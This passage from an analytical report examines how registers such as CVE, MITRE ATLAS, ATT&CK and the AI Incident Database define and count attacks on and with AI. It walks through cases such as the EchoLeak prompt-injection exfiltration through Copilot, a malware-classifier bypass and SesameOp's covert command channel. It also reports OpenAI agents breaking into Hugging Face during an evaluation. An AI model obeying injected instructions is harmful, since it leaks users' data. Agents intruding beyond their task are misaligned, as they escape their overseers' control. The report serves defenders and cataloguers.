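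NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases. A model that misreads an altered stop sign is applying its parameters as trained, and any other model might do something similar. The company compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. The database runs the commands as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed them on unchecked. NVIDIA likewise wants identifiers assigned to the software that exposes a model without limiting or monitoring queries.

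NVIDIA makes one possible exception for backdoors planted by poisoning training data, because the resulting weights are a particular file that users can identify and remove. Even then, it thinks checking where data and models come from will often be the better answer.

The second question is a good one and rules out most academic attacks on image classifiers. The first is harder to apply than NVIDIA suggests. "Performing inference as designed" describes how a model computes its answer, so it would be true of any answer, including one that lets malware through. But if the model's intended function is to recognise malware, a wrong verdict is a failure to perform that function.

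The Cylance bypass shows the difficulty. According to Skylight, the antivirus model gave an almost perfect score to a hacking tool with pieces of one particular program attached. This failure obviously weakened security. The bias towards that program was peculiar to the product, and the vendor changed the model in response. So the answer to both questions seems to be yes, and no application around the model had failed to "sanitise" anything. The comparison with SQL injection also fits poorly, because a programmer can reliably separate data from commands, but nobody can reliably tell a misleading file from an ordinary one, which is why the model is needed.

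Others agree with NVIDIA that CVE suits models poorly but draw a different conclusion. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that CVE was built for static flaws in code and calls for a separate, global database of AI vulnerabilities. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues instead for extending the existing arrangements for sharing vulnerabilities, on the grounds that poisoning and evasion now fall outside them. A separate database would not solve the administrator's problem, because its entries would go out of date in the same way. But it could record information that fits awkwardly in a CVE record, such as how often an attack works.

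Prompt injection has been easier to settle, because the fault usually lies in an application. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024) is a copy, kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, of a companion list to CVE that classifies types of weakness. It includes an entry for software that builds a prompt from outside text without neutralising it. By late November 2026, 32 CVE records cited that weakness. One concerns GitLab, a site for sharing and managing code, where an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (CIRCL). GitLab could name the affected and repaired versions, as for any other bug.

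The figure of 32 is a poor measure of how many such flaws have CVE numbers, because authorities can describe a flaw by its effect or file it under a more general weakness. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, instead used a team of AI agents to read the records. The agents sorted disclosures from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain, and "adversarial AI". A narrow attack catalogue would include only the last group.

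### Guidance from 2023 to 2026

The CVE Board has discussed AI since at least July 2023, when it gave a "model training issue" as an example of something outside CVE's scope and noted that the programme needed to tell the public what was in scope (CVE Board 2023). The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.0* (2024), in force from August 2024, made the decision to assign an identifier technology neutral. Three Board members discussed that change in the We Speak CVE podcast episode *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*. Under a technology-neutral rule, an authority that assigns identifiers can't exclude an issue just because it involves AI, but neutrality doesn't settle whether a fooled classifier is a flaw.

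The programme published a first blog post on AI and planned a series. By late August, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2024), a working group had found flaws in AI tools straightforward and was struggling with three other questions:

- Is poor output from an AI product a vulnerability?
- Is it a vulnerability if an organisation takes a product trained on medical conditions and gets bad results in business?
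- How should a record identify the affected version of a service that changes daily?

The present rules partly address these problems. Behaviour with no effect on security should not count, which excludes ordinary poor output and the misapplied medical product. A record can identify a product by date as well as version, which helps with services that change daily, provided that someone recorded the date.

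Agreement on harder cases came slowly. That December, a member warned the CVE Board (2024) that outside organisations might define the scope of AI identifiers if the programme did not. The working group then surveyed its members on which cases should receive an identifier. On 22 January, the CVE Board (2025) heard that the results were "surprisingly mixed". These members had volunteered to consider the question, so authorities with less interest in AI probably disagree at least as much.

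The group then compiled a sample of existing AI-related records and wrote a playbook (CVE Board (2025)). It presented a draft on 1 October, covering prompt injection and bugs in which just loading a model file runs an attacker's code. According to the minutes, the group stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than models (CVE Board (2025)). That is close to NVIDIA's position, though "most" allows for problems in the model itself, as in the Cylance case. The 2026 rules on what counts as a vulnerability still have no separate test for AI.

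In 2026, much of the programme's attention moved to AI that *finds* flaws. More than 700 people registered for a 30 July forum on the subject, where speakers described duplicate reports, false positives and overloaded maintainers (CVE Program (2026)). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would initially run for six months and let leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws their models discover. The companies must supply reproducible evidence and have a person validate it.

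Most of the flaws that AI models find will presumably be in ordinary software. Searching CVE for "AI" will therefore return records of flaws found by a model mixed with records of flaws in AI products.

### What bug-bounty programmes exclude

Companies that pay for reports must also decide which model failures they want reported. Most exclude bad answers that harm nobody, or only the person who asked.

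When OpenAI opened its security programme in April 2023, it excluded the content of prompts and responses. The exclusion covered jailbreaks, hallucinations (confident false statements), and getting the model to write something offensive or malicious. Microsoft excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker and answers that are simply wrong or offensive. Anthropic sends jailbreaks to a separate programme.

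Google's October 2023 criteria are the most useful for resolving the dispute about crafted inputs. An altered input was in scope if it could reliably make a security control misclassify something to the attacker's advantage, but out of scope if the wrong answer offered no plausible way to harm Google or its users. By this standard, fooling a malware detector counts and fooling a photo-sorting tool usually doesn't. The Cylance bypass would therefore count, which seems right, and not every image classifier would need a vulnerability number.

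Practice varies more among smaller companies. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI security explicitly. Among policies that stated whether they accepted reports of a given attack, 90% accepted model extraction, 80% adversarial examples, 71% prompt injection and 27% jailbreaking. Since 18% of 264 is about 48 vendors, these last four percentages can't describe the whole industry, and some may rest on a handful of policies.

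A vendor can accept a report without thinking the flaw deserves a CVE identifier. The high figure for adversarial examples may reflect only companies' curiosity about them. The exclusions matter for an attack catalogue because they affect where evidence ends up. A researcher who finds a new jailbreak that no programme will pay for may well post it on social media, with less detail than a company would have required.

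A jailbreak exploits what a model learned, so most definitions, including a narrow one, count it as an attack on the model. A company that declines to pay for reports of jailbreaks is making a budget decision, and the exclusion doesn't show that no attack happened.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database exists to index "the collective history of harms or near harms" from AI systems in use. Its editors define an incident as a case in which an AI system is implicated in an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. They separately classify an alleged danger that has not yet led to a known harm as an "issue".

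The words "alleged" and "implicated" make the definition broad. "Alleged" allows the editors to accept a public report without establishing that it is true. An AI system can be "implicated" even if it did not malfunction and nobody attacked it.

Five entries on the database's front page in September 2026 show the effect. In two, American police officers used a licence-plate reading system to track women they knew. In the others, a man in Florida allegedly made sexual images of a former neighbour, a man was reported to have used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on children in Zürich, and an AI medical scribe added a false statement about drug use to a patient's record. None of the five was an attack on a model, since people misused a working system in the first four and the scribe made a mistake on its own.

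This breadth makes sense for studying the harm that AI does, because the women were tracked whether or not the plate reader was working properly. It also explains why Tidjon and Khomh had to discard most of what they found when they searched the database for attacks. The database includes events because of their consequences, whatever caused them.

A successful attack that neither harms anyone nor comes close to doing so does not clearly count as an incident, so the definition is narrower in this respect than an attack catalogue's.

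### EchoLeak in six registers

EchoLeak, the flaw that let a single email extract a company's data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good event to try on all these rules because its facts are not in serious dispute. Aim Security's attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions for Copilot. The wording seemed to address a human reader, which got it past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections.
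2. The employee later asked Copilot a question. The software looked for relevant material and gave the model the email along with internal documents.
3. The model followed the instructions and put private information into the address of an image, using a link format that another filter failed to remove.
4. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, by way of a Microsoft address that it had permission to contact. The request carried the information to the attacker.

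Microsoft repaired its service and published the identifier CVE-2025-32711 in June 2025. As the maker, it had the first right to decide whether to assign an identifier, and other authorities should normally accept a maker's judgement that a flaw exists. Under the current rules, step 1 alone would probably not qualify, because a prompt-injection filter is an imperfect detector. Steps 3 and 4 add specific weaknesses in the product and a loss of confidentiality. The identifier covers the combination, and the rules favour a single identifier when a flaw depends on several conditions together.

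The other registers give different answers.

| Register | Does EchoLeak belong? | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | Yes | An exploitable weakness in a product can breach confidentiality |
| ATLAS | Yes, as an exercise | Researchers' demonstrations qualify |
| ATT&CK | No | Real adversaries must have used the behaviour |
| NIST's taxonomy | Only as an example | It classifies types of attack, here prompt injection, and doesn't list events |
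| AI Incident Database | Doubtful as an incident, better as an issue | Nobody has reported harm or a near miss |
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | No | There was no real attack in which AI was used |

The last of these is a list of AI-assisted attacks. The AI Incident Database is the least certain case, because an editor could call EchoLeak a near harm on the grounds that many companies used Copilot while the flaw existed. But if exposure alone were enough, every serious flaw in a popular AI product would be an incident, and few would be left for the separate category of issues.

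If a criminal had used the same email to rob a company, the CVE record would hardly change, since the product and the weakness would be the same. ATLAS would list the case as an incident instead of an exercise, ATT&CK's editors could consider the behaviour for inclusion, and the AI Incident Database would have the harm it requires. An event's absence from a register can therefore mean that it was harmless, that it was a demonstration, or that it was outside the register's scope. The number of registers that mention an attack is a poor measure of how serious it is, because it mostly reflects how many definitions the attack fits.

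### AI as the attacker's tool

*AI Hacking Incidents*, the list at hackingincidents.ai, is meant to track attacks in which the attackers used AI. On 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries, each covering one operation that a model provider, security firm, government or news organisation had made public. It also grades the evidence that AI was involved.

| Grade | Evidence that the attacker used AI | Entries |
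|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states it and has direct evidence, such as recovered prompts | 146 |
| Strong | A credible firm or agency infers it from traces, such as code that a language model seems to have written | 110 |
| Suspected | It is plausible, but the evidence is thin or second-hand, or is the attacker's own claim | 33 |

This is a better guide to evidence than ATLAS's two labels because it grades the individual case. But a case can be graded "confirmed" without a second party having checked it. Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the 146 confirmed entries do not. Many presumably rest on a provider's statement about its own logs, which nobody else can see. The grade also covers only the use of AI, not whether the attack succeeded.

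The entries rose from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. In 197 of the 289, AI only assisted a person, for example by imitating a voice. In the other 92, AI carried out some of the attack autonomously or semi-autonomously. None of these attacks were recorded in 2024, 13 were in 2025 and 79 were in 2026. The compilers warn that they are counting published reports, and investigators now have more reason to look for AI and mention it, but changes in reporting alone can't easily explain a rise from none to 79.

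Anthropic, a model provider, matched 832 accounts it had banned to attack techniques. A provider can read the attacker's prompts but often can't see what happened to the victim. Investigators working from the victim's end can usually see what happened but not the prompts. Anthropic also used a different unit, the account. The campaigns to copy Claude involved thousands of accounts, so the 832 could belong to far fewer attackers. They also include only people Anthropic caught.

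ATT&CK now covers AI-assisted attacks too. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, added a campaign entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, and added "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled" techniques to its section on company networks (MITRE). The names suggest that AI-focused techniques are attacks on AI and AI-enabled techniques are attacks that use it.

### SesameOp

The line between tool and target is least clear when attackers misuse an AI service. In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders were investigating a long-running intrusion when they found SesameOp, a backdoor, which is a program that gives an intruder continuing access to a computer. They described it that November. To avoid attracting attention, SesameOp received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service that lets programs create and use AI assistants.

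The intruder left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account. The malware connected to the account, collected a command, ran it on the victim's computer, and posted the encrypted result back as a message. To anyone watching the network, this looked like a program using a popular AI service.

According to Microsoft, the SesameOp malware used an OpenAI account only as a place to leave messages and used none of the features that run a model. Any online service that stores text would have worked. Microsoft found no vulnerability or misconfiguration in OpenAI's service, so there was no flaw to give a CVE number, and the CVE rules exclude the malware itself. OpenAI disabled the intruder's key and account.

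MITRE included SesameOp in ATLAS. The case shows defenders that traffic to an AI provider may carry an intruder's orders, and it makes Check Point's later demonstration, which used the Grok and Copilot websites as a similar channel, look less speculative. But SesameOp was not an attack on a model, or on OpenAI's service in any ordinary sense. It wasn't much of an AI-assisted attack either, because the AI service only provided a reputable address for the intruder's traffic.

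### Should an attack catalogue include AI-assisted attacks?

One argument for including AI-assisted attacks is that the same people have to deal with them and with attacks on machine-learning systems. A security team that reads ATLAS to protect its chatbot also has to worry about phone calls that use cloned voices. Another argument is that an attack can both use AI and target it. The ProKYC kit uses AI to forge a face, which is then used against an identity check that also uses AI. An editor who excluded every AI-assisted attack would leave out this attack too.

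Adding AI-assisted attacks to ATLAS would change what the catalogue is about. ATLAS had 68 case studies in July 2026. If MITRE added all 289 entries from *AI Hacking Incidents*, then, ignoring a small overlap, about four fifths of the combined catalogue would come from a list of attacks that *use* AI. Anyone looking for ways to protect a model would have to search through entries on romance scams and ransomware. The remedies also differ. An accountant who gets a video call from a fake finance director needs a rule about confirming payments, and that rule is the same however the caller faked the director's face.

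ATT&CK's new techniques further weaken the argument for including AI-assisted attacks on ordinary companies in ATLAS, because these attacks now have a place in a catalogue that most security teams already use. When ATLAS began, an attack of this kind that its editors rejected might not have fit in any other catalogue.

A workable rule would be to include an attack if the attacker deceived, altered or copied an AI system, or used it without authorization, and to refer readers elsewhere for the rest. ProKYC belongs because it is designed to deceive a face check. The use of stolen credentials to run language models also belongs. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists those thefts too, which is reasonable because a stolen model can be both the target of one crime and a tool for the next. The fake finance director case doesn't belong because the attacker deceived an accountant, not an AI system.

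SesameOp would also be excluded, unless its intruder turned out to have stolen the key. If it were kept because it abused an AI company's service and the company could act against it, the same reasoning could apply to all 832 accounts that Anthropic banned, including any whose owner only wanted help with a phishing email. SesameOp already fits ATT&CK's technique for command channels that run through legitimate web services.

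These rules are all written for cases in which somebody is using the tool. According to an August 2026 account by the independent evaluator METR, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that July during a cybersecurity evaluation. Because AI was the intruder and an AI platform was the target, the case could fit in either a catalogue of attacks on AI or a list of AI-assisted attacks. But neither definition specifies whom to name as the attacker when the agents were not carrying out a person's plan to break in.

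## How catalogue entries are reviewed, revised and counted

Once an attack fits a catalogue's definition, someone has to write it up, check it and publish it. How they do this affects what readers can conclude from the entries, especially from their number.

### From submission to publication

In 2020, contributors emailed MITRE a summary of the attack and a mapping of its steps to techniques. The process now uses a structured file. According to MITRE's *ATLAS Data*, a guide to the public repository that holds the catalogue, the website checks an uploaded case study against a schema, which defines the fields a file must have and what they may contain. MITRE then generates each release from templates of its tactics, techniques and case studies, and runs automated tests on the data.

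A published entry has a name, a description, a type (incident or exercise), an attacker, a target and a date. It also shows when MITRE created and last changed the entry. Most entries have references, and incident entries include who reported the incident. The entry then lists the steps of the attack, each with a technique, a tactic and a pointer to the next step.

The automatic checks can catch a missing field, but only a person can decide whether the attack happened as described and belongs in the catalogue. The published fields don't show who submitted or reviewed an entry.

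MITRE has published some of the criteria, including the file format, the difference between an incident and an exercise, and the maturity levels. The most explicit list of requirements still dates from 2020, and the catalogue has outgrown it. Editors must judge for themselves how much evidence is enough, whether to include steps that nobody took, and which technique best fits a step.

The entry that MITRE added in November 2025 on iProov's face-swapping demonstration has no references and doesn't name the service that the red team attacked. For ATT&CK, by contrast, MITRE asks anyone who contributes information about an attacker group or its software to include at least one public reference (MITRE).

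In the other case, researchers at Lumia Security took login tokens from the memory of the desktop apps for Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. None of the three vendors accepted this as a flaw it should fix. Anthropic closed the report because the attack was local, Microsoft replied that the attack didn't bypass a security boundary, and OpenAI thought any repair was up to Microsoft. MITRE published the case anyway and included the three replies. This seems right, because readers can judge the dispute for themselves.

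### Mapping an attack to techniques

The entry on Google Photos is a fairly short example of mapping. Researchers at the company Skyld extracted machine-learning models from the Android app, and MITRE divided the case into seven steps.

| Step | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers worked out which machine-learning toolkit the app used and searched for its model files | Discovery | Discover AI Artifacts |
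| They collected model files from several places in the app | Collection | AI Artifact Collection |
| They recovered the files, intercepting encrypted ones after the app had decrypted them | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via Cyber Means |
| They had full access to the models | AI Model Access | Full AI Model Access |
| An attacker could use the models to compute misleading inputs | AI Attack Staging | White-Box Optimization |
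| The inputs could evade or degrade face and object detection | Impact | Evade AI Model |
| A competitor could copy Google's features more cheaply | Impact | AI Intellectual Property Theft |

Another editor could reasonably have labelled and divided the steps differently. MITRE describes exfiltration as stealing data from "your network", but the researchers took the files from an app that anyone can download. The second and third steps could also be combined.

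The last three steps are things an attacker could do, as in the Clearview and container entries. The data uses the same word, "employs", to link all seven steps to their techniques. Anyone who uses these links to count how often attackers evade models will therefore include Google Photos, although the entry records no attempt to fool its models.

### How often analysts agree

Researchers measure agreement between analysts with statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. If pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, then:

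κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two analysts read the same sentences and decide whether each describes phishing. They agree on 90% of the sentences, but because few sentences mention phishing, they would agree on 70% by chance. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7), or about 0.67. Researchers conventionally call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement.

Figures from recent studies of mapping to ATT&CK mostly fall in that range. The highest, 0.76, comes from *CTI2TTP* (2026), whose annotators labelled reports sentence by sentence. They had a written protocol covering the most common sources of disagreement, and they trained on worked examples.

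In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), researchers labelled summaries from 83 incident reports. Mean agreement (kappa) was 0.68 across 114 techniques, but only 65 (57%) reached the study's quality threshold of 0.7. They left out sub-techniques, the finer divisions that ATLAS and ATT&CK both use, and including them would probably have lowered agreement further.

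Checking someone else's mapping is closer to a reviewer's job than choosing one from scratch. For *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two cybersecurity researchers used a three-point scale to rate whether 147 existing mappings were right. Their agreement was 0.67, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement. This task should have been easier than choosing from more than 200 techniques, yet they still disagreed on some mappings, so a second reader seems to be a useful check but not a decisive one.

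These statistics can also leave out disagreement about what needs a label. *CTI-HAL* (2025) reports an average of 0.70 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha. For one report on a phishing campaign, one annotator made 22 annotations and the other made 19. Eleven of these overlapped, and the annotators agreed on eight of the 11, which gave an alpha of about 0.65. But together they made about 30 different annotations (22 + 19 − 11), so they fully agreed on only about 27% of them.

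Two editors who agree on most steps of an attack can still map the whole attack differently. If they have an 80% chance of choosing the same technique at each step, independently of the other steps, they will produce identical mappings of a six-step attack only 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

All these studies concern ATT&CK. Agreement on ATLAS could well be lower, since many of its techniques are newer and analysts have had less practice with them. The July 2026 data are somewhat inconsistent. In the last six entries, nine steps use the technique AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to use one of its tools. The editors put six of these under privilege escalation, two under execution, and one under lateral movement (spreading to other systems).

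Some of this variation makes sense because one technique can serve several aims. In the lateral movement step, for example, ChatGPT emailed the malicious prompt to new victims. It is less clear why an agent's running a search with a malicious argument counts as privilege escalation, while its opening a file that contains a secret key counts only as execution.

### Renaming and revision

In September 2025, MITRE ATLAS renamed the technique LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. Case studies refer to a technique by its number, here AML.T0053, so the new name appears in old entries without anyone editing them. This keeps the catalogue consistent, but it can change what an old entry seems to mean. "Compromise" suggests that an attacker broke something, while "invocation" covers any occasion when the attacker gets a tool to run. A reader who sees the new name can't tell that an earlier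 editor chose the old one.

The tactics in ATLAS have changed too, although there were 16 in both June 2021 and July 2026. The creation dates in the current data suggest that in January 2022 MITRE replaced ten of the 14 tactics it had borrowed from ATT&CK with its own versions and dropped the other four. Privilege escalation and credential access returned in October 2023, command and control in April 2024, and lateral movement in October 2025. Someone comparing entries from different years could easily mistake these editorial changes for changes in what attackers do.

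Revising a case study takes more work, because somebody has to read the new evidence. MITRE added its entry on the theft of access to language models in April 2025, almost a year after the security company Sysdig had reported it. According to a note in the entry, the attack is still developing and the entry covers only Sysdig's initial report, so readers have to look elsewhere for what the thieves did next.

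An entry's modification date shows that the entry changed, but not what changed. Readers can find the changes by comparing releases, which are now named by date. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) preserves a summary of release 2026.05. Anyone who publishes a count from ATLAS should name the release used, because repeating the count a month later may give a different result.

### Monthly and half-yearly releases

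Between June 2021 and October 2025, MITRE ATLAS published 18 updates, about one every three months, with gaps of up to seven months. By May 2026 it had moved to monthly releases. MITRE updates ATT&CK roughly every six months, with occasional smaller releases.

An entry finished at a random time waits on average half the interval between releases, or about two weeks with monthly releases and three months with half-yearly ones. Corrections wait just as long, so monthly releases also allow mistakes to be fixed sooner. But the release schedule was often not the main cause of delay. The entry on phishing pages with altered logos, apparently the user submission of September 2025, appeared almost three years after the paper it describes.

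The longer interval gives ATT&CK's users more time to prepare for big changes. MITRE explained in March 2026 why it would split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic in two, made the change in April, and published guidance on moving to the new tactics. Each ATT&CK release comes with a detailed list of changes for people to read and another for software to process. ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic in July, so anyone using both catalogues had to match its tactic to ATT&CK's two.

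A catalogue's maintainers may reverse a decision even when they had more time to check it. In October 2026, MITRE restored an ATT&CK technique for delivering malicious mobile apps, nine versions after the last one that included it.

Some small mistakes did get through in ATLAS's July 2026 release:

- The advice on guardrails, which are controls on what goes into and comes out of a model, tells readers to log its decisions but links to the wrong record.
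- The record on model alignment cites papers from 2026 but gives July 2025 as the date of its last change.
- The release as a whole has a modification date in May, although MITRE changed several records on 31 July.

None of these errors would mislead a defender badly, but they show that automated tests can pass data with the right format and the wrong content. Such errors matter more in a case study. Monthly releases suit a catalogue of attacks on new products, provided somebody rereads the entries later. MITRE could publish an entry quickly, as it did with those on OpenClaw, and mark it as provisional until a second editor had checked it against the original sources.

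### Counting case studies

The number of case studies has grown much faster since autumn 2025.

| Release | Case studies |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | 13 |
| October 2021 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 42 |
| July 2026 | 68 |

The two figures for 2021 come from MITRE's release notes, *June 2021* (2021) and the October notes that followed. The November figure comes from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* and matches the creation dates in the official data. As of July 2026, the identifiers run from AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0067.

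Secondary sources can give outdated counts. In August 2026, the training organisation EC-Council gave a total of 57, which was probably correct for an earlier release. It also counted 170 techniques, presumably including sub-techniques, although the May release had 101.

MITRE added 18 case studies in the four years to September 2025 and 35 in the next ten months, so the monthly rate rose about ninefold. Attacks may well have become more common as more companies adopted AI, but the increase has other causes.

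A rise in the number of entries can partly reflect editors catching up on older attacks. Of the 15 case studies that MITRE added between April and November 2025, ten have dates before 2025, and the oldest is from 2022. Sorting entries by attack date would give a better picture, but the listed date can also be misleading. The phishing entry is dated December 2022, when the paper came out, although the phishing pages came from July logs.

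Sponsors also paid for more editorial work. Cunningham and Dotter credit 20 or more case studies partly to Secure AI, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's project on ATLAS. These probably include most of the cases added between the end of April 2025 and February 2026, when the total rose from 32 to 52. In the project's first phase, in 2024, Colter and colleagues looked for new cases themselves instead of relying only on submissions. If MITRE stopped looking, the catalogue would probably grow more slowly even if attacks continued at the same rate.

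The catalogue's scope has also widened. Industrial Cyber's *MITRE and Microsoft add data-driven generative AI to MITRE ATLAS* reports that the November 2023 update on generative AI included new case studies. In December 2025, MITRE added LAMEHUG, malware that uses a language model to write its commands. Ukrainian authorities attributed the malware, which targeted Ukraine's security and defence sector, to a Russian state-backed group. Because LAMEHUG used AI to attack ordinary computers, a catalogue limited to attacks on machine-learning systems would have left it out.

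The number of case studies in ATLAS seems only to go up. The identifiers have no apparent gaps, which suggests that MITRE has never removed a case study. Clearview still counts as one case study, and so does a campaign that used 24,000 accounts to copy Claude. The total is a good measure of how much material ATLAS offers its readers, but a poor measure of how often people attack machine-learning systems, and its growth rate is an even worse measure of that.

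### Who contributes and who pays

Seven of the nine case studies added in November 2025 came from companies that sell security products or services, and the other two came from the blog Embrace the Red. ATT&CK also depends heavily on security companies, whose employees make up much of its long list of named contributors. These companies investigate break-ins for customers and run software on many networks, so they see attacks that might otherwise never become public, such as SesameOp.

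An entry in ATLAS is also good publicity. Trend Micro told readers that "Only 31 studies have been accepted" since 2020, and presented its own study as a contribution to the security community. PromptArmor, a company that assesses AI risks, uses a web page titled *MITRE Atlas* to invite visitors to see how the catalogue "leverages PromptArmor insights", and lists the page in the same menu as its customer case studies.

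This probably affects which attacks reach MITRE, though it doesn't make them any less real. A company has good reason to submit an attack that its product would stop, and much less reason to submit one that a change in office procedure alone would prevent. Attacks for which nobody sells a remedy may therefore go unreported.

A vendor can also influence the categories. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, helped MITRE ATLAS develop the agent techniques added in September 2025. Two months later, MITRE added a case study in which Zenity attacked a customer-service agent it had built, modelled on one used by the consultancy McKinsey. MITRE has since used one of the new techniques, theft of data through an agent's tools, to classify demonstrations by two other companies, Check Point and Radware.

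Members of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense fund its work on ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their part in the latest phase, including security companies such as CrowdStrike, Fortinet and AttackIQ, five banks, the hospital operator HCA Healthcare and the manufacturer Siemens. This mix gives some protection against bias, because a bank that buys security products gains nothing from exaggerated threats. Members also promote the results. For example, AttackIQ hosted a webinar with the Center in July 2026 about the latest Secure AI release (Infosec Conferences (2026)).

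Formal safeguards are easier to find for ATT&CK than for ATLAS. In February, MITRE (2026) announced an independent advisory council to support ATT&CK's integrity and long-term future. For ATLAS, the software index Ecosyste.ms lists a contributing guide and a changelog in the data repository, but no governance file and no list of code owners, the people who must approve changes. MITRE may have internal rules that serve the same purpose. Outsiders can propose corrections in the repository, but it had only four open issues at the end of March 2026. This may mean that few people check the entries.

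Most ATLAS entries name the people who carried out or reported the attack, so readers can look up what those people sell. This is currently the catalogue's best protection against commercial bias. MITRE could save readers this search by adding a field for commercial interests, like the declarations that medical journals require from authors.
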